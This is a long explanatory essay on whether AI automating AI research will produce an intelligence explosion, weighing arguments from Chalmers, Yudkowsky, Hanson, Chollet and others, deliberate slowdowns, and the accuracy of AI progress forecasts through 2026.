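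The apple-picking model still allows for an explosion, because each generation of AI can reach higher than the last. Progress sustains itself if every doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect plenty of them in prompts and in the software around a model, where tests need little compute, and fewer in the early stages of training, where testing whether a change works at scale needs a lot.

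The model also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers and the new easy gains that a human discovery can open up. Agents have improved a lot since March 2026, so the estimate of which improvements they can find is out of date. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic shows that the easy gains had not run out by October. But frequent releases of better models could make a series of separate jumps look like steady acceleration, so we can't infer from this finding how many harder improvements remain.

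### Deliberate and political brakes

People can also slow AI progress on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That total is less than a tenth of what the world was spending on AI chips and data centres each year by 2026, and companies can build elsewhere. Opposition would matter more if it spread, particularly if progress continues to depend on growth in compute.

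Governments can act more quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Such an order affects an intelligence explosion most if it also restricts how a company uses its models internally, because AI research takes place inside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres.

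Companies have reasons to slow down, but also strong reasons not to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement in the filing as the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it.

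A month later, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

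A six-week delay can have such a small effect if researchers keep finding better methods while they wait. Training then starts from a more advanced point, which makes up much of the lost time. Rival companies also continue at full speed. Slowing the research itself could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If models arrived every two months and each one was needed to build the next, that wait would lengthen the cycle by almost a quarter.

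The leading companies have not yet tried slowing down together. In September, Anthropic proposed that these companies publish how they divide their compute, and said it expected its own figures to change under a coordinated slowdown. Outsiders could then see whether a company that had promised to slow down was moving compute away from developing more capable models.

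## Do the general arguments for and against an intelligence explosion succeed?

People argued about whether to expect an intelligence explosion long before anyone could measure how much AI contributes to AI research. They reasoned from general facts about intelligence, evolution, science and economies. Some critics deny that AI progress would keep accelerating. Others accept that it might, but doubt that the rest of the world would change as quickly.

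### Good's argument in premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's short passage as an explicit argument, so critics have to say which premise they reject. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

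1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the conclusion is weaker than the claim that an explosion would compress years of progress into months.

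Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can extend. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training for longer, whereas reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than 100-fold after 49 such steps. This reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

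Chalmers offers only modest support for the thesis. He notes that Turing's design ability differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. One example can't show that returns stay proportionate for dozens of generations, and Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians. Chalmers also concedes that if the thesis is true on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Estimates of r largely avoid this problem because they compare software efficiency with research effort, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

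The argument doesn't require general intelligence either. It requires only that one ability, such as programming, helps to produce successors with more of it, and that other abilities rise along with it. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely the other abilities would follow. Abilities can rise very unevenly, since some models prove famous theorems but make mistakes about simple pictures.

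### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back if it uses its thinking to improve itself. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces.

| k | Yudkowsky's term | What happens |
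|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each improvement leads to smaller ones, and progress dies down |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy |
| Far above 1 | Explosion | One system improves itself rapidly, without waiting for new chip factories |

The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes, which is why Ord emphasizes generation time.

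Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, largely because of the pace of human evolution. By his dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If additional thinking had been of little use, more efficient neural circuits would have led to a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better circuits must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

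Yudkowsky also argues from the mathematics of natural selection that evolution would have almost stopped if later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny advantages. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations.

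Farming, science and computers let people accomplish more, but nobody could use these gains to add neurons to their own brain or make their neurons faster. An AI could buy more chips and rewrite its own software.

The fossils suggest that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, but they provide no evidence about improvement beyond that level. Yudkowsky accepts that selection may have acted more strongly on brains in later periods. If so, the second step took more selection than its dates suggest. Gingerich also found long periods in which brain volume did not grow, which are hard to reconcile with steady returns.

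Steady returns would not be enough for an explosion, even if the evidence for them is taken at face value. Suppose the same amount of effort always produces the same gain in intelligence, and an AI's research effort is proportional to its intelligence. Then dI/dt = cI, where I is intelligence and c is a constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if research effort rises by a larger percentage than intelligence does, for example because the AI also runs faster or in more copies. Such an increase is plausible for software, but human evolution provides no evidence for it.

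Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI without outside help would either get stuck or break through quickly, with few systems in between. But AI systems have had plenty of outside help. If Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is about right, today's feedback loop would fade on its own but can more than double the pace of algorithmic progress while people keep adding staff and chips. There may therefore be a long middle stage between getting stuck and breaking through.

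### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to become better than people at nearly all mental tasks eventually, but he doubts that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks. He has defended this view since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which the two later published as a book.

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many different tasks, each of which depends on many well-made components. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he draws a comparison with industries, where better software gave Google a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He argues that to overtake the world, an AI project would have to out-innovate specialists in thousands of areas at once, while those specialists sold their improvements to one another.

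A sudden takeoff would require an AI to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works for a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement, according to Hanson (2023, quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*). Inventions with even one of these properties are rare.

AI Impacts reports that examples of large, "lumpy" innovations could change Hanson's mind. The transformer is a good candidate, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2023. It also shows that a single discovery can help in many areas. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that its inventors wanted to improve machine translation, but it turned out to work for generating images and many other tasks.

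But the transformer also supports Hanson's argument, because its inventors published it and competitors soon used it. A breakthrough that spreads this way speeds up the whole field without putting one project far ahead. Secrecy or concentrated compute could change that, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use a large share of the world's compute. Any explosion now seems more likely to start in a few very large companies than in a small project, the scenario Hanson considered implausible.

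Hanson also expects fast change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that AI would eventually make the world economy double every one to 12 months. It now doubles about every 15 years. The two disagree more about whether one project would control the growth than about whether growth would speed up.

### Diminishing returns and complexity

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He adds that self-improvement can continue forever and still have a limited total effect if each gain is half the last, as in the shrinking percentages above. The complexity of some problems may also impose limits. If each additional stop on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more stop in the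 same time.

The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a similar argument on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In chess, added computation brings smaller and smaller improvements, and designing machines may be similar. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its level after T years would be roughly proportional to T log T. Between years 100 and 1,000 it would rise about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Felten's example shows that self-improvement need not lead to the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow, but it isn't evidence that AI research follows this equation.

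Complexity theory mostly describes the hardest cases of a problem, and useful cases are often easier. A delivery company needs only a good route, not the best possible one. Searching for mathematical proofs is also hopeless in the worst case, but in 2026 AI models helped prove theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. These examples weaken the argument from complexity, although they don't show that returns to AI research are high.

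Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, proposed another limit, the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about intelligence, he argued, the harder it becomes to learn more. This assumes that progress in AI requires understanding intelligence, but developers have trained very capable models whose inner workings they barely understand. Nathan Lambert adapts the idea in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), expecting friction and repeated work to increase as companies add agents and compute. His version has held up better, because researchers still know little about the returns to very large teams of agents. Naam shares Lambert's doubts about these returns in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

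### Does it matter that ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He takes the hypothesis to mean that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, that this growth will accelerate, and that the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold back the whole process, and that chips will run into physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess. He concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it needs.

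The chess example depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The argument that ideas get harder to find depends on how much harder they get, and Bloom and colleagues' figures differ enormously between fields. From the early 1970s to 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of the technology for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Crop yields doubled about once in 50 years, while research productivity fell by 5% a year. If research effort rose at that same rate, it grew about 12-fold over the period, which makes r only about 0.3.

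Ideas became harder to find in both chip and crop research. But if better chips had automatically brought a proportionate increase in chip research, progress would have accelerated, while progress in crop research would have slowed under the same feedback loop. Most central estimates for AI software lie between 0.8 and 1.9, and we can't tell from Thorstad's general point about ideas whether the true value is above or below 1.

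*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) shows how an economy could overcome diminishing returns. In its model, discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result depends on the assumed values, and Ord's point about generation time still applies, because real development cycles can't shrink to nothing.

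METR's findings at Anthropic supply some of the evidence that Thorstad found missing. They support the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development, but not the claim that the acceleration would continue if compute and staff were held fixed.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. A child who grew up without language or other people would accomplish very little, even with an excellent brain, and most people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve exceptional problems. He concludes that improving only an AI's "brain" would soon stop helping, because its surroundings would limit what it could do.

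Experience with AI agents supports Chollet's premise. On his ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra did far better with software that managed its memory well. But that software was part of the AI's surroundings, and developers could improve it quickly, which weakens his conclusion. AI agents can help write such software, along with tools and practice tasks. They can't produce chips or experimental results as easily, so Chollet's objection is strongest where it coincides with the limits on compute and experiments.

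Chollet's other main argument comes from the history of science. Science also improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. But he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years. He attributes the lack of acceleration to harder problems, longer training and the growing difficulty of coordinating so many people.

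Progress in physics is hard to compare objectively across half-centuries, and transistor counts grew exponentially over much of the same period. Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment applies here too, because scientific discoveries never gave scientists better brains. Discoveries also didn't automatically produce more scientists, whereas more efficient AI software lets a company run more artificial researchers on the same chips. New copies of a model also need no education, though they still have to coordinate.

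Chollet made the same claim about mathematics, saying it was not advancing much faster than in 1920. The proofs of 2026 make this claim much harder to defend.

### Is the feedback loop too weak?

Naam relies more on recent data than on general principles. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's case in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research less than the last, faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and there is no sign of acceleration.

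Naam published the essay in September 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the last point less than six weeks later. The other three points have held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. A company can keep accelerating under these conditions if investors keep paying. The acceleration would sustain itself only if AI raised research productivity faster than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowered it.

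Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies that models will improve at AI research the way they improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. They improved so much because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. AI research also has checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game.

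Patel also cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can work on both without being experts in other subjects. If AI systems can do that work, they don't need to master the whole economy first. Patel accepts that they haven't, and says current models are worse than people at almost everything.

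Cindy Wu, a critic Patel responds to, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. Developers have to turn a vague goal into a test that a model can't pass by cheating. Models perform near chance when choosing between research proposals, which supports Wu's objection. Patel's comparison with mathematics works best for improvements that a quick test can detect, and less well for deciding what to test.

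Smith doubts that so much should depend on this debate, and wrote in an introduction to Naam's essay that AI would probably soon surpass people in most or all respects even without an explosion. So even if critics are right that the loop is too weak, machines could still outpace people through ordinary exponential growth.

### From better AI to a changed world

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often hold together: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the third in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower process of people and institutions adopting those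 products. Factories, for example, took several decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

Evidence from software development is consistent with slow adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity far more than it raised software releases or downloads. Much of the extra work therefore never reached users.

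Medicine has delays that better software can't easily remove. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but a drug found this way needs the same clinical trials as any other, and doctors must wait to see how patients do. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Instant discovery would shorten the process only from 12 years to eight. AI could still help more patients by picking drugs less likely to fail, but each trial would take just as long.

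None of this is evidence against acceleration inside AI companies. A laboratory could make ten years of AI progress in one year without any new drug reaching patients. It can also adopt AI in its own research without waiting for regulators or customers. Within months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter, far faster than factories adopted electric motors.

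Outside the laboratories, the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that capable AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could reorganize a company's records, connect old software to new systems and train the staff, which no electric motor could do. Productivity studies can't yet rule this out, since they reflect earlier models and the few uses companies had learned to make of them. But even very capable AI would have to wait for clinical trials, construction and changes in the law.

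Slow adoption could also limit the acceleration itself. If AI progress continues to depend on rapidly growing compute, companies need customers or investors to pay for it, and spending would soon have to reach trillions of dollars a year. Businesses that gain little from AI won't pay that much. In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output finances more research, but this feedback is weak if output barely rises. An explosion driven by software alone would not need that money, but r would have to stay above 1 with the chips companies already had.

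## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The best-known early forecasters expected machines to match people decades too soon. Since 2024, most forecasters have instead expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Few forecasts in either period were about the acceleration claim, so the record shows more about how well people predict test scores and sales than about how well they can predict an intelligence explosion.

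### The early dates

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, which was 29 years after their deadline. Simon made a much broader prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
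|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | Wrong: the deadline was 1985, and they still can't |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that people will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | On greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open until the end of 2030 |
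| Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Machines match human intelligence by 2029, and the Singularity comes in 2045 | Open |

Simon's forecast was wrong. Good's is harder to judge, because someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should expect to be wrong almost half the time. Vinge and Kurzweil could still be right, but their forecasts will be difficult to score. Whether Vinge's "greater-than-human intelligence" exists depends on which abilities count, because models' abilities are so uneven. Kurzweil's Singularity requires machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

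### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts are easier to score because most concern published numbers. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict benchmark scores and other figures for the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants worked in AI but had little experience, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and the general public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026.

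| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest median) | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
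| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but his two forecasts of benchmark scores were far off.

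The AI Digest readers had predicted progress on FrontierMath almost perfectly months before Todd joined the panel, so it was possible to foresee. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he guessed that it would settle halfway between the old pace and the new one, but it continued at the new pace. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, though it can reflect as much improvement as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

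Some forecasts were too high. The AI Digest readers overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Todd expected leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably convincing. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, when the best model had a horizon of just over two hours.

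Company leaders have been too optimistic about AI progress, but how inaccurate their forecasts look depends on the scoring method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a prediction as missed if it has not come true by its date. By August 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd instead measures the delay, and estimates that what company leaders expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Both methods are reasonable, but the first gives no credit for a prediction that comes true a year late. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Musk's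 prediction is still not true.

### A forecast revised too soon?

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them.

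The January forecast has turned out more accurate than the correction. METR's November estimate for public models was up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median and far below 100 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because METR used a new and harder set of tasks, and unreleased models may do better. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was a weak reason to discard a seven-week-old forecast, because its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

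LEAP's panelists made a similar prediction about the horizon for 80% success. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, it asked them about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% of respondents thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it an even chance, and 50% considered it unlikely. In 2022, the median answer was "about even chance".

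AI Impacts got different answers when it asked about the same idea in another way. In the 2016 survey, it asked researchers how likely technological progress would be to become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. These researchers mostly expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one. All of these questions were about technology as a whole, so a researcher could give a low answer and still expect AI research to speed up greatly.

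Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come 69 years after the first. Either many respondents read the questions differently or they hadn't thought the matter through, and in both cases a single date from such a survey deserves little trust.

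In spring 2026, LEAP instead asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because the experts left a 20% chance that it would not happen this century, they would give AGI an even chance only by a date somewhat later than 2050.

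A prediction about a panel's opinion is easy to mistake for a prediction about the world. Someone who expects 30% of the panelists to agree with a statement may think the statement's chance of being true is much higher or lower than 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, revised its first report on the panel after a critic pointed out an error involving a question of this type.

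Interviews can show why people disagree, which is hard to learn from a survey. Field and colleagues held 25 interviews with researchers in August and September 2025. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Many researchers, both optimists and sceptics, expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out. One said that an explosion would seem closer if models got better at judging ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. Results on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety proposals, show little sign of such improvement so far.

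Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they were confident partly because they had seen earlier objections fail. But several people also described pressures that could divide the two groups even if both had the same evidence. People who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, companies need to impress investors, and academics who take an intelligence explosion seriously risk looking like crackpots.

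We can't tell from the interviews how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about acceleration in AI progress. METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet this definition.

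The experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after the first stage of training were the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up.

METR then asked how certain discoveries would change these estimates. When asked to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or thought that something else, such as compute, would still limit progress. The experts in the study considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

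The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would quickly change the physical world.

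With so few participants, one or two people could shift a median considerably, and METR found signs that some had understood the definition differently. The outcome is also still open, because the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic falls short of the threshold, covers only one company and uses a different measure.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

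Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each year after that, the most likely year is 2027. But the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is only 45%, so the median falls after 2029. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that newspapers exaggerated how much the group had pushed back its forecasts by comparing the original most likely year with medians from later forecasts.

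The AI Futures Project has published median forecasts for the arrival of AGI from two of its members, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The figures for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

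| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, and later raised that figure to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were behind. AI's uplift to software research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters decided that they had overestimated the uplift at the start of 2025.

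Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

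Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, their August model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This could mean that the model was badly wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or some of both. Lifland and colleagues mostly accept the estimate. In one calculation, they keep only the simulated futures that match it, half of which contain a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

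At the low end of METR's range, the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold, with 80% of it due to AI. AI's contribution would then be a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, which is a much weaker reason to change the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### How much to learn from the misses

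A list of famous failures can't show how often forecasts are wrong. People still quote Simon because he was confident and wrong, and AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Sceptics have made mistakes too, but fewer people keep track of them. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a prediction in July 2025 about AI's progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI has since made the kind of progress Schmidt predicted.

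The recent underestimates are also not independent of each other. Nearly all the forecasts Todd scored cover the same 18 months, and someone who didn't expect the faster trend after 2024 to continue would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons together. The underestimates are good evidence that forecasters reacted too slowly to one change, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate progress in the next 18 months, especially if they have now corrected for it, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025.

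Optimistic forecasts help company leaders raise money and hire staff, but these leaders also see unreleased models and internal results. Their incentives are a reason to check their predictions against outcomes, and by Todd's scoring those predictions have been more accurate than the superforecasters'. The AI Futures Project gives limited weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, since many other researchers disagree. It adds that if nobody at the companies expected AI to automate programming by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it will happen.

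Skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting acceleration. Among the AI Digest readers, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups could extend the same trend lines, but they disagreed about what happens afterwards. To predict acceleration, a forecaster also has to know how much research speeds up as AI improves and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to automate programming, so even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show when that will happen.

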